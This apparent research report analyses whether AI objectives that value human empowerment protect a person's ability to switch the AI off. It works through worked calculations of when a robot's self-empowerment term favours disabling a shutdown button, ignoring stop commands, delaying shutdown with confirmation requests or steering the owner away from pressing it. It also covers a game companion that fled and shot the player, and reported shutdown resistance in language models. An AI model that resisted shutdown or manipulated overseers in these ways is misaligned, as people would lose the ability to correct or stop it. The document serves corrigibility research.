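# Does Valuing Human Empowerment Protect the Human's Power to Switch Off an AI?

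## What empowerment measures and what shutdown does to it

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. Researchers first proposed it as a general-purpose drive for organisms and robots that would pull them toward situations with many options and away from dead ends. Others have since suggested building an AI whose objective rewards the empowerment of people. Part of the appeal for AI safety is that such an AI might be corrigible, meaning disposed to tolerate or assist correction, including shutdown.

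Suppose a household robot cooks, carries laundry and fetches medicine for its owner, who can stop it with a switch on the kitchen wall. The robot could disable the switch by pulling out its wire. If the robot's objective gives some credit for the owner's empowerment and some for its own, its own empowerment counts in favour of pulling the wire, since a stopped robot can influence nothing, while the owner's counts against it, since the owner would lose the ability to stop the robot. Which consideration is stronger depends on how the designers measure each kind of power, how far ahead the robot plans, and how much the owner relies on it.

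### Counting influence in bits

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treated an agent's actions as a message sent through the world. The agent performs a sequence of actions, the world responds, and some steps later the agent's sensors register a result. If an observer could work out from the sensor reading which actions the agent took, the actions made a difference. If the reading comes out the same whatever the agent does, they made none. Mutual information expresses this in bits: it is the amount that the reading reveals, on average, about the actions. Empowerment is the largest mutual information the agent could produce by any way of choosing its actions:

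$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A^n;\, S_{t+n})$$

Here $A^n$ is a sequence of $n$ actions starting at time $t$, $S_{t+n}$ is the sensor reading $n$ steps later, and $p(a^n)$ is a probability distribution over action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity. Later work often replaces the agent's sensor reading with the state of the world, and this report uses that version from here on.

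In a deterministic world, empowerment can be calculated by counting the outcomes the agent can reach. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome before one knows the actions, minus the uncertainty after one knows them. When every action sequence has exactly one result, the second term is zero. The first term is largest when the agent spreads its choices evenly over the reachable outcomes, and it then equals the base-2 logarithm of their number. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives this proof and credits it to Salge, Glackin and Polani's introduction to the field, also called *Empowerment* (2013).

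A robot that can reach any of 4 rooms has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of empowerment, and one that can reach 8 rooms has 3. Ten different routes to the same 4 rooms still give 2 bits, because only distinguishable results count. Noise lowers empowerment. For example, two reliable commands with different results give 1 bit, but if each command produces the other's result one time in ten, they give about 0.53 bits. If each command is equally likely to produce either result, empowerment is 0.

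Empowerment measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, give the example of an agent that might like to stand where it could jump off a cliff, even though it would never jump. Likewise, a working off switch adds to the empowerment of the household robot's owner even if nobody touches it for years.

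### Off for an hour and off for good

A stopped robot has only one reachable outcome, whatever would have happened without it, so its empowerment is $\log_2 1 = 0$. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) gives the general condition that capacity is zero when every action leads to the same next state. Salge and colleagues equate vanishing empowerment with the agent's death, and note that an agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a natural aversion to dying. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a safety mechanism turns the robot off whenever it comes too close to a person, and the robot's empowerment in that zone is zero.

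A pause button, which stops the AI reversibly, and a destroy button, which stops it for good, have the same effect at the moment of shutdown. They differ only when the calculation extends past the restart. At the start of a five-step pause, a three-step measure of the robot's empowerment is zero, as it would be if the robot had been scrapped, but an eight-step measure includes some steps in which the robot is running again.

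The more common way to bring in the future is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. The next step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the present one, the step after that $\gamma^2$ times, and so on, so the AI's horizon is longer when $\gamma$ is closer to 1. As an illustration, with numbers that come from none of these papers, suppose the robot has 3 bits of empowerment at every step while it runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its discounted total is $3/(1-0.9) = 30$ bits. It would lose 12.3 of those in a five-step pause starting now, and all 30 if it were destroyed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it would lose 14.7 bits in the same pause and its whole total of 300 if destroyed. Lengthening the horizon tenfold therefore increases the loss from the pause by only about 20%, but multiplies the loss from destruction by ten.

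### Power as the ability to attain goals

Empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it ignores what people want, so a person who can rearrange a thousand grains of dust scores well on it. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that the measure lacks a clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They propose a replacement, which this report calls goal-attainment power. They define it first for a single goal, then for a single person, and then for a whole population over time.

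A goal, for them, is a set of states of the world in which the person has what they wanted: all the states with tea on the table, say. For each goal $g$ that a person $h$ might conceivably have, the robot computes how well $h$ would do at attaining it from the current state $s$:

$$C_h^{g}(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ already holds in } s \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_h^{g}(s')\big] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

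Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states $s'$, and the result, $C$, is a discounted probability. If an owner who wants tea would get it in exactly two steps with probability 0.8, and $\gamma_h = 0.95$, then $C = 0.95^2 \times 0.8 \approx 0.72$. The robot needs a model of how the owner would behave if they wanted tea, but it doesn't need to know whether they do. The model can include the owner's mistakes and limited attention. Channel capacity excludes these limits because it assumes the best possible use of the available actions.

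The second step adds up the goals and takes a logarithm:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^{g}(s)^{\zeta}$$

If the person can achieve any one of $k$ goals with certainty, the sum is $k$ and their power is $\log_2 k$ bits. One bit is therefore a free choice between two certain outcomes. The exponent $\zeta$, which must exceed 1, gives less weight to unreliable options. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), compares a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. With $\zeta = 2$, the value they favour, the certain outcomes give a sum of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, or 1 bit. The coin tosses have four possible outcomes, each with probability $1/2$ if its toss is chosen, so the sum is $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, or 0 bits. With $\zeta = 1$, both choices would give 1 bit.

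Next comes aggregation over people, and then over time and uncertainty:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma_r^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}$$

$P$ is the power of everyone at one moment, and $L$ is the long-run quantity the robot tries to increase. Both formulas add up penalties for *lack* of power. With $\xi = 1$, a person with 0 bits contributes a penalty of 1, a person with 1 bit contributes one half, and a person with 10 bits contributes about a thousandth. Taking away someone's only bit therefore raises the total penalty by one half. Giving more power to a second person who has 1 bit can't make up for this, because that person's penalty was only one half. The sum over time works the same way, so a period of helplessness counts much more than a period of abundance.

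| Parameter | What it governs |
|---|---|
| $\gamma_h$ | The person's discount factor. Smaller values put the emphasis on goals attainable soon |
| $\zeta$ | Preference for reliability. Larger values favour goals the person can count on |
| $\xi$ | Aversion to inequality between people. Larger values protect the least powerful more |
| $\gamma_r$ | The robot's discount factor. Smaller values put the emphasis on people's power in the near term |
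| $\eta$ | Aversion to inequality over time. Larger values favour a smooth path over peaks and troughs |
| $\rho$ | Aversion to uncertainty about how much power people will have |
| $\beta_r$ | How hard the robot maximises. Smaller values leave more randomness in its choices |

The last parameter is part of the robot's decision rule, not the measure. Heitzig and Potham want the robot to maximise only softly because they think their formulas almost certainly miss some aspects of power that a robot that maximised relentlessly would sacrifice.

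### Why a switch is worth one bit

Suppose the owner can bring about any one of 8 household outcomes, which is 3 bits of empowerment. A working pause button that doesn't affect those outcomes lets the owner combine each one with "robot running" or "robot paused". That makes 16 combinations, or $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. With 1,000 outcomes, the button would double the number to 2,000 and again add one bit.

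Heitzig and Potham require any acceptable measure to make a person's power in two combined situations the sum of their powers in each, provided that the situations don't interact and each joint goal combines a goal in one with a goal in the other. The formula for $I_h$ meets this requirement. Probabilities of independent events multiply, so the sum over joint goals is the product of two separate sums, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. When a person can bring about either outcome of a yes-or-no choice with certainty, the sum is 2, and their power is $\log_2 2 = 1$.

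This argument depends heavily on independence. If pausing the robot takes away half of the owner's household outcomes, because nobody else can reach the top shelf or drive to the pharmacy, there are 8 combinations with the robot running and only 4 with it paused. The total is 12, or about 3.58 bits, so the button adds a little over half a bit, compared with a full bit if pausing left all 8 outcomes available.

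### The combined objective

The household robot's objective can now be written down. At each step it earns

$$w_H \times (\text{human power}) \;+\; w_R \times (\text{the AI's own empowerment})$$

and it adds up these amounts over the future with a discount factor. The first part is the human term and the second is the self-term. The weights $w_H$ and $w_R$ set the rate at which the robot would trade one against the other. Heitzig and Potham's objective corresponds to $w_R = 0$, although their robot may still protect itself where its survival is useful to people. The closest precedent for a sum with both terms is a computer-game companion that Salge and Polani describe, whose behaviour came from a linear combination of several types of empowerment.

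The two terms aren't comparable just because both are measured in bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, computed empowerment and goal-attainment power on the same 50,000 randomly generated one-step situations, each with eight actions and five outcomes. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, while goal-attainment power, with $\zeta = 1$, averaged 1.228 bits. A designer who sets $w_H = w_R$ but uses a different measure in each term has therefore not given humans and AI equal weight in any obvious sense. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also decline to claim that either measure is a safe objective by itself.

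### Three questions about the switch

"Will the robot let its owner switch it off?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

*Does the AI leave the switch working?* This question arises before anyone presses the switch. Heitzig and Potham's button model addresses it by having the robot decide which buttons to enable. Pressing an enabled button then takes effect without any further decision by the robot.

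A switch that physically cuts the power works whether or not the robot obeys. But many stop commands are requests, spoken or sent to software, and the robot decides whether to comply after the owner has given the command. Its calculation may come out differently at that point. Before the command, the ability to stop the robot is an open option that adds to the owner's power. Afterwards, the owner has used the option, and the robot is comparing a future in which it keeps running with one in which it doesn't. A robot that recalculates at every step could therefore keep the switch connected all week and then ignore it on Friday. If that is its policy, though, the owner never had the option. The goal "robot stopped" had a capability of 0 all along, and an accurate calculation would not have counted the extra bit of power.

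Empowerment measures can miss an AI's influence on whether anyone presses the switch. The robot might leave the wire in place and stop promptly on command, but hide the scorched saucepan so that the owner has no reason to press. Channel capacity takes the maximum over everything the owner could do, so it is the same for an owner who presses the switch daily and one whom the robot has talked out of ever pressing it. Goal-attainment power has a similar gap. It depends on how well the owner would attain each goal if they had it, and a robot can change which goal the owner has without changing any of those figures. The self-term also rewards the robot whenever a press is avoided.

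## The case that an AI's own empowerment works against the off-switch

Designers have ordinary engineering reasons to give a robot a self-term. A household robot that takes no account of its own condition may fall down the stairs or run out of battery during an errand, and then it can't help anyone. Designers can write a rule against each accident they foresee, but they won't foresee all of them. Salge and Polani proposed replacing such rules with empowerment, which a robot could apply in situations nobody had planned for.

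### Three quantities in place of three laws

Their paper's title refers to the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. Under these laws, a robot must not injure people or let them come to harm. It must obey orders, unless this breaks the first law. And it must protect itself, unless this breaks either of the others. Salge and Polani accepted the laws' general sentiment but saw no way for robots in 2017 to interpret a word like "harm", whose meaning lawyers dispute in court. They replaced each law with a channel capacity, which a robot can calculate from a model of how actions change the world.

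Robot empowerment is the original empowerment measure, taken from the robot's actions to its own sensors, and it replaces the law of self-protection. A robot that maximises it stays in positions that let it respond to many different challenges.

Human empowerment measures how much a person's actions can affect what their own sensors detect. The robot chooses its actions to keep the person's options open, and this goal replaces the law against harm.

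Human-to-robot empowerment, which Salge and Polani call transfer empowerment, measures how much the person's actions can affect what the robot senses. It captures part of the purpose of the law of obedience. The robot can increase it by staying where the person can influence the robot and by responding consistently to each action, so that the person can learn to direct it with gestures. Salge and Polani added this measure because the other two give a robot no reason to stay nearby. A distant robot neither helps nor hinders the person, so small changes in its position don't affect human empowerment.

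Human empowerment and human-to-robot empowerment differ only because people and robots sense different things. Salge and Polani point out that the two would be identical if people and robots could both sense the whole environment. So when the calculation uses the state of the world instead of sensor readings, human empowerment already includes the person's control over the robot, including control of the switch.

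They also criticize the "kill switch" as a default safety measure. Stopping a robot in the middle of a vital task can injure someone, and some dangers require the robot to act. But this is an argument against relying on shutdown, not for letting the robot prevent it.

### What the simulations showed

Salge and Polani illustrated the proposal with small simulations and earlier work by colleagues. In one earlier experiment, engineers programmed a physical robot to follow a person while maintaining its own empowerment. The robot kept away from walls and obstacles. It also avoided a narrow passage between it and the person because the passage would have restricted its movement, so even this mild self-protection competed with its task of following the person.

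In another simulation, a laser beam blocks a person's way but can't hurt the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam so the person can get past. This is true only when the person is close enough to cross the beam. A robot standing right beside the person lowers their empowerment by getting in the way.

The simulation most relevant to the off-switch includes a safety shutdown, so the robot's own empowerment is zero within a fixed distance of a person. But human-to-robot empowerment is slightly higher in a ring around the person at that distance, because the person can step forward to stop the robot or step back to keep it running. The ring lies where the robot's own empowerment begins to drop. Salge and Polani explain that control over a shared variable, here the robot's position, is limited, so if one agent has all of it, the other has none. A robot that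 maximised its own empowerment would stay out of the ring, while one that maximised human-to-robot empowerment would tend to enter it. Salge and Polani map the two quantities separately and don't work out what a robot with both goals would do.

Human-to-robot empowerment counts the person's ability to steer the robot as well as to stop it. In another simulation, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear view of them, and human-to-robot empowerment is highest when the robot is at a distance, outside the shutdown zone. A robot could therefore score well by following gestures from a place where the person can't stop it.

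Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2016), in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, applied the same ideas to a companion character in a dungeon game. When enemies threatened both the companion and the player, a companion maximising a weighted mix of its own and the player's empowerment first escaped death, then rescued the player, then dealt with the remaining threat to itself. Salge and Polani defend this order, arguing that the player had health to spare and might reasonably accept a minor wound to keep the companion.

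The player could also kill the companion with an arrow, which makes the bow the closest thing in these scenarios to a destroy button. The companion's model treated all the player's possible actions as equally likely, so it always included some chance of an arrow, and the companion avoided the line of fire. Salge told Quanta Magazine, in *How to Build a Robot That Wants to Change the World*, that the companion was "very afraid of you". This behaviour followed from the self-term and the prediction that the player might shoot; nobody had programmed it.

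The fix, called a trust assumption, made the companion predict that the player would never do anything to remove the companion's empowerment. This made it less inclined to flee, but only because it no longer predicted the arrow. If an owner does intend to scrap a robot, the assumption is false, and if the robot then corrects its model, it again has its original reason to avoid the owner.

The companion also occasionally shot the player. Losing spare health points made no difference to what the player could do over the next few steps, so the injury did not lower the player's calculated empowerment. Salge told Quanta Magazine that the team addressed this by modelling the loss of ability that comes with injury and by giving the player's empowerment somewhat more weight than the companion's.

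### Weights, rankings and a conjecture

Asimov's laws come in order of priority, and a designer could rank the three quantities the same way, with human empowerment first. Salge and Polani think this would be impractical because some action nearly always offers a tiny gain in human empowerment, so the robot would never consider the lower-ranked quantities. A weighted sum avoids this, but somebody has to choose the weights, and it isn't obvious that any choice is better than an arbitrary one.

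Salge and Polani give the example of a robot that must either scratch one person or allow the destruction of every robot on earth. Protecting the person from the scratch seems wrong, they explain, because people would lose far more in the long run without robots to help and protect them. They conjecture, but don't test, that a robot that maximised only human empowerment, with a good enough model and a long enough horizon, would preserve itself whenever that was useful to people. The term for the robot's own empowerment would then be a short-term proxy for the term for human empowerment.

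### How large the pressure is

The self-term's opposition to shutdown can be calculated directly. The figures below are illustrations and come from none of the cited papers. Suppose the robot has $e$ bits of empowerment at every step while it runs, and write $w$ for the weight of the self-term ($w_R$ in the combined objective). A permanent shutdown now costs $w \cdot e$ at this step, $\gamma w \cdot e$ at the next, and so on:

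$$w e + \gamma w e + \gamma^2 w e + \dots = \frac{w\,e}{1-\gamma}$$

With $w = 0.1$, $e = 3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total is $0.3/0.01 = 30$. With $\gamma = 0.999$ it is 300.

Suppose that the human term has a weight of 1 and that the owner normally has 3 bits of power. To prevent its own destruction, the robot would leave the owner with no power for up to about ten steps in the first case and about a hundred in the second.

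Those figures apply when the alternative is certain destruction. Before anyone presses the button, the robot has to compare a future where the button works with one where it doesn't. If the owner presses a working destroy button with probability $q$ after each step, the self-term's expected total falls from $we/(1-\gamma)$ to $we/(1-\gamma(1-q))$. The table gives this loss for $q = 0.001$, along with the losses from certain destruction and a five-step pause.

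| Loss to the self-term ($w = 0.1$, $e = 3$) | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|
| Certain destruction now | 30 | 300 |
| A five-step pause now | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Leaving a destroy button working, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a press after each step | 2.7 | 150 |

Raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lengthens the robot's horizon tenfold. This multiplies its expected loss from leaving the destroy button working by about 55, while the loss from destruction itself grows only tenfold. With $\gamma = 0.99$, most of the weight falls on the next few hundred steps, when the owner probably won't press the button. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the robot also gives substantial weight to steps after a likely press. A self-term that looks harmless at a short horizon can therefore become a strong reason to disable the button at a long one, even if the owner is no more likely to press it.

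Making $w$ smaller weakens the incentive to avoid shutdown, but no positive weight removes it. Cutting $w$ from 0.1 to 0.01 divides every figure in the table by ten, but destruction at $\gamma = 0.999$ still reduces the weighted self-term by 30, the same as with the larger weight and the shorter horizon. Channel capacity can't fall below zero, and a stopped robot's capacity is zero, so a permanent shutdown gives the self-term its lowest possible value at every later step. If the rest of the objective is evenly balanced between running and stopping, even a tiny weight makes running score higher.

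A pause can be different, because the robot may come back with more empowerment than it had. Suppose the owner needs five steps with the robot off to fit a second arm, which would raise its empowerment from 3 bits to 4. With $w = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the pause lowers the self-term by about 1.5 and the new arm raises it by about 9.5, so pressing the pause button increases the self-term overall.

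The robot's action depends on how heavily the human empowerment term weighs against the robot's own. Heitzig and Potham's button model can be used to calculate this.

### Resistance without a self-term

Leaving an AI's own empowerment out of its objective doesn't remove its reason to resist being switched off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) repeats a well-known example of a machine whose objective is to fetch the coffee. The machine will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so a sufficiently intelligent one has a reason to disable its switch. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, extends the argument to almost any goal that takes time.

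Let $X^*$ be how much of its goal an AI would expect to achieve if nobody ever intervened, $v$ the probability that somebody does, and $L$ the average loss when they do. The AI then expects to achieve

$$X^* - vL$$

Suppose a robot can keep the house clean for 100 days if no one stops it. If there is a 10% chance that someone will stop it, and being stopped would lose 50 clean days on average, it expects 95 clean days. If it could reduce that chance to 2%, it would expect 99. The same calculation applies to almost any other goal, and it doesn't include the robot's own empowerment.

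Clark acknowledges that earlier writers on AI risk had established the direction of this effect, and he calls his claim "nearly analytic" once he has stated its conditions. The claim doesn't show whether an AI with this incentive will act on it, since the AI may lose more by resisting than it gains.

To test whether an AI could reach the conclusion unaided, Clark gave eight current language models the premises in abstract form and asked what followed. Six models, in most of their answers, derived both the loss from possible intervention and a reason to reduce that loss. The numbers are rough because each model gave at most ten answers and a single AI model scored them all, and Clark draws no conclusion about the motives of deployed systems. Deployed language models, which have no explicit self-term, have resisted shutdown in tests, though mostly at low rates. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu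 and colleagues (2026) found that none of seven current models complied fully in every scenario.

Clark allows several exceptions. An AI can sometimes delegate its goal or start a process that needs no further attention, so a later shutdown would not set back the goal. An AI may also expect people to catch its mistakes. If the household robot knows that it sometimes confuses two medicines, an owner who can interrupt it makes it more likely to deliver the right one. Uncertainty about the objective can have a similar effect. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that seeks to maximise a rational person's utility, but is unsure what that utility is, has no reason to resist when that person switches it off.

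Clark's argument also doesn't apply to agents with deliberate gaps in their preferences. Clark assumes that the AI can rank any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed building agents with such gaps, so that they have no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one.

Goals that require human welfare are only a partial exception. An AI with such a goal would defeat its own purpose by getting rid of people, but it could still make them less likely to intervene, for instance by controlling what they find out. Clark concludes that a welfare goal protects people's control only if it counts their informed control as valuable in itself. This is one reason to consider a human-empowerment term, which is meant to value people's influence directly.

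Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that even if staying switched on helps with almost any goal, it does not follow that almost any agent will resist shutdown. Staying on may help an agent achieve one of its goals and hinder another, such as respecting people's preferences. We cannot infer that the agent will resist on balance without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. The objection applies directly to an AI with both a human term and a self-term, since it has at least two goals that may conflict over the switch.

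Thorstad also restates a theorem of Thornley's that shows the same dependence. Under six conditions on an agent's preferences and planning, the agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

### What the self-term adds

Even if most goals already give an AI some reason to avoid shutdown, a self-term adds a more lasting one. An ordinary goal provides a reason only as long as the AI is useful for that goal. Once the coffee is on the table, a coffee robot without a self-term loses nothing if someone switches it off. With a self-term, it would still lose something, because the term adds to its total at every step it runs.

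The case is even clearer if the owner wants to scrap the household robot and install a newer model that does every job equally well. The laundry still gets done and the owner can do as much as before, so neither the robot's tasks nor the human term gives it a reason to object. The self-term still includes the loss of 30, because it measures only this robot's influence, not its successor's.

Most of Clark's exceptions fail for a robot that values its own empowerment, because permanent shutdown reduces that empowerment to zero. This is true even if the robot can delegate the laundry, though its owner's corrections may improve its work and a press of the switch may tell it something about what the owner wants. In Thornley's theorem, an agent's other goals might favour a press or count against it, depending on the situation, but a term for the agent's own empowerment always counts against pressing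 a destroy button.

Salge and Polani's conjecture bears on whether a self-term is worth including despite this drawback. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead can't work out that its owner will need it next week, so a self-term helps by keeping it off the stairs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and the same weight as before, the pressure against permanent shutdown is only 3. If the conjecture is right, a far-sighted robot with a good model would look after itself for its owner's sake even without a self-term. Adding one would change what it does mainly in cases where its survival doesn't help people, and at $\gamma = 0.999$ the pressure in those cases is 300. The self-term would therefore do the least good in the kind of AI where it creates the most pressure against the off-switch.

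## The case that valuing human power protects the off-switch

A working switch lets the household robot's owner attain goals that include "the robot is off". If the robot pulls out the switch's wire, the owner can't attain any of those goals until somebody reconnects it. In the simplest case, the owner loses one bit of power at every step, even if they would never have pressed the switch.

If disabling the button takes one bit of empowerment from the owner at every step, that loss can outweigh the self-term. Suppose, as before, that the human term has a weight of 1 and the self-term a weight of 0.1, that the robot has 3 bits of empowerment, and that the owner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of pressing a destroy button after each step. Suppose also that the owner can do everything else equally well without the robot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving the button working lowers the self-term by 2.7, while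 the owner's extra bit adds about 91 to the human term over the robot's expected lifetime. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the figures are 150 and 500. The gain is larger than the loss in both cases, but the ratio falls from about 34:1 to about 3:1.

### What a disabled switch takes away

This reason for leaving the switch alone doesn't depend on doubt about what the owner wants. In *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot defers because a press gives it information about the owner's utility, so a robot that already knew the utility would learn nothing from a press. Heitzig and Potham's robot never forms beliefs about anyone's actual goals, so however long it lives with its owner, "robot off" remains a goal the owner might have.

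That protection would weaken if the designers let the robot learn which goals the person is likely to have. Heitzig and Potham suggest a middle ground in which the robot weights each possible goal according to how likely the person is to have it. If the robot came to put only 1% of the weight on goals that require it to be off, a switch worth one bit under equal weights would be worth less than 0.02 bits.

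The human term also gives the robot a reason to improve the switch. With a human discount factor of 0.99 and $\zeta = 2$, a switch that works on the next step is worth 0.99 bits, slightly less than one because "robot off" is a step away. If the switch is in the cellar and the owner needs 50 steps to reach it, it is worth only 0.45 bits. The robot could therefore add about half a bit at every step by helping move the switch to the kitchen.

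However, adding an option can reduce a person's measured power. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that chooses how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one, and who makes mistakes more often as the list grows. The best number is roughly $(e^{\beta_h}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta_h$ measures how accurately the person chooses. With $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is about 6. A person with six options picks the one they want 60% of the time, and with seven only 55%, so their measured power falls very slightly. If the seventh option were a stop command on a crowded touchscreen, the robot would have a small reason to leave it out. A separate wall switch that nobody confuses with the other commands avoids the problem.

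When the robot serves several people, the switch is best protected when its owner has little other power. Suppose a bedridden person controls nothing except whether the robot runs. Disabling the switch would reduce that person's power from 1 bit to 0. Heitzig and Potham prove that with $\xi = 3$, the robot could not make up for this loss by giving any amount of power to up to seven other people who already have 1 bit each. An owner with many other options has less protection, because the robot can make up for a bit lost by disabling the switch with a bit gained elsewhere.

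### Why the robot would make promises

Many stop commands are requests, and a request is useful only if the person knows how the robot will respond. In a small example that Heitzig and Potham worked through in 2025, a robot can do task A or task B, and a person can press either of two buttons. The robot may do one of the tasks immediately, promise to do A after one button and B after the other, or say nothing and react to the buttons according to a private plan.

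If the robot simply does A, the person can attain one goal for certain and has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits. If it makes the promise and the person always presses the right button, the person can attain either goal and has 1 bit. If it keeps its plan private, the person can't tell the buttons apart and tosses a coin. Each goal then has a probability of one half, the sum is $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$, and the person has $\log_2 (1/2) = -1$ bit. On this measure, a robot that is willing to obey but keeps its plan private leaves the person with less power than one that offers no choice.

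The promise is valuable only if the person can use it. With $\zeta = 2$, someone who presses the right button less than about 71% of the time would have more measured power if the robot just did one of the tasks.

In this version, the robot assumes that people expect it to behave in the worst way it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham say they chose this assumption to give the robot a reason to make promises, not because it is realistic. Their 2026 paper makes a weaker assumption, that a single, perfectly rational person thinks the robot might do anything it hasn't ruled out. It also assumes that the person's goals don't depend on whether the robot makes a promise. Under these conditions, they claim that the robot does best to commit at the start to the policy it would have followed anyway.

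Part of the proof is straightforward. The robot behaves the same with or without the promise, so any plan the person had before still works just as well. But the person now knows how the robot will react and may find a better plan. No goal becomes harder to attain, and some usually become easier. For example, an owner who knows that "stop" will work can let the robot carry a pan of hot oil past the cat, because they can halt it if the cat moves.

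The proposition also claims that no other promise would do better, but the proof of this seems mistaken. In the two-button example, the robot's best policy without a promise is to do A whatever the person presses, since the presses are random. Promising to follow that policy gives the person 0 bits, while promising to follow the buttons gives up to 1. The mistake matters for the off-switch because a robot that would ignore "stop" without a promise may still have good reason to promise to obey. As stated, the proposition implies that the robot should only announce that it will ignore the command.

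Even so, the robot has no special reason to promise to stop rather than to do something else. Heitzig and Potham describe a robot that has a fixed number of buttons and labels each with a policy, choosing the labels that together best cover the person's possible goals. Suppose the owner might want tea, clean laundry, medicine, a swept floor or a stopped robot, and there are four buttons. If each policy achieves exactly one of these goals with certainty, any four of the five policies give the owner 2 bits, so the robot is as likely to leave out "stop" as "tea".

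### Asking for confirmation before obeying

People also give commands by mistake, and a robot that values their power has a reason to check what they meant. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the robot to do either A or B. The robot first commits to a number $k$. It will act once the person has given an order and confirmed it $k-1$ times in a row. Each input takes one step and has a probability $\epsilon$ of being a mistake. If the inputs don't all agree, the process starts again.

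The person gets what they want in a given round with probability $p_k = (1-\epsilon)^k$, and has to start again with probability $q_k = 1 - p_k - \epsilon^k$. The remaining possibility, $\epsilon^k$, is that they make the same mistake every time and the robot does the wrong thing. Adding up all the rounds, and discounting each step by $\gamma_h$, gives the capability

$$C = \frac{\gamma_h^k\, p_k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\, q_k}$$

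A larger $k$ makes a wrong action less likely but takes longer. With an error rate of 10% and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the best choice is two inputs, so the robot asks for confirmation once and then obeys.

The 2025 paper has the robot asking back twice with the same numbers. This is a different result and not just a different way of counting. Heitzig and Potham's earlier formula discounted the failed rounds but left out the time taken by the final, successful one, which made long confirmations look cheaper. Working out both formulas shows how close the leading options are:

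| Inputs before the robot acts | Capability, 2026 formula | Capability, 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 2 | **0.964** | 0.984 |
| 3 | 0.958 | **0.988** |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.980 |

The AI asks a person more questions if they are more patient, and with $\gamma_h = 0.999$ the 2026 formula gives three inputs. The number of inputs first rises with the person's error rate and then falls, because a very error-prone person often fails to confirm a correct order. With $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the best number is three at a 30% error rate but two at 48%.

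Heitzig and Potham point out that a robot maximising the human's channel capacity would have no reason to ask, since that measure leaves out human mistakes. They add that if the robot used a discounted version of channel capacity, as Myers and colleagues did in 2024, it would obey immediately. So the simpler measure makes the robot obey faster in this case, even if the person gave the order by accident.

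One request for confirmation seems sensible for a destroy button. It is less clearly desirable for a pause, which the owner can undo, and in an emergency the extra step could cause a harmful delay. The model doesn't distinguish these cases because A and B both end the interaction.

The calculation also sets the robot's discount factor to zero, so the robot considers only how much power the person has at the moment of choosing. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that also values later power to ask for confirmation more often, because every delay keeps the person's choice open longer. Such a robot could therefore put off a shutdown by asking for confirmation, limited only by its earlier commitment to a definite $k$.

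### Cannell's argument for empowering other people

Jacob Cannell makes a broader case for an AI that values human power in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that whatever people turn out to want in the long run, they will be better able to get it with more knowledge, health, wealth and influence, so an AI that plans far enough ahead doesn't need a detailed model of human values. As the discount factor approaches 1, he claims, the best plan for increasing a person's power becomes nearly the same as the best plan for achieving that person's goals, for most goals they might have.

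Cannell expects developers to build good estimates of empowerment anyway, because an AI can use its own empowerment as a drive while it learns. Making a selfish AI altruistic would then mostly mean applying the estimate to people's futures instead of the AI's own. He concedes that both kinds of AI would begin by gaining power for themselves, since even an altruistic AI needs power to help anyone, so people would struggle to tell them apart by their behavior.

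Cannell's essay contains no argument about an off-switch. He says that corrigibility is useful only if an AI starts out with the wrong objective, and unnecessary if human empowerment is the right one. He mentions unplugging an AI's output wire only to explain why an AI that measures its own influence needs a realistic model of itself. A formula that assumes the AI can always act would not account for its inability to act when unplugged.

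Cannell comes closest to the one-bit argument in the discussion below the essay, where he writes that an AI truly seeking a person's empowerment would try to give that person power over the AI as well. He also thinks it plausible that such an AI would one day hand all its computing resources to people whose minds run on computers, having concluded that it "no longer has a reason to exist". Both remarks support the view that a human term favours human control, but neither deals with a person who wants to stop the AI before it agrees to stop.

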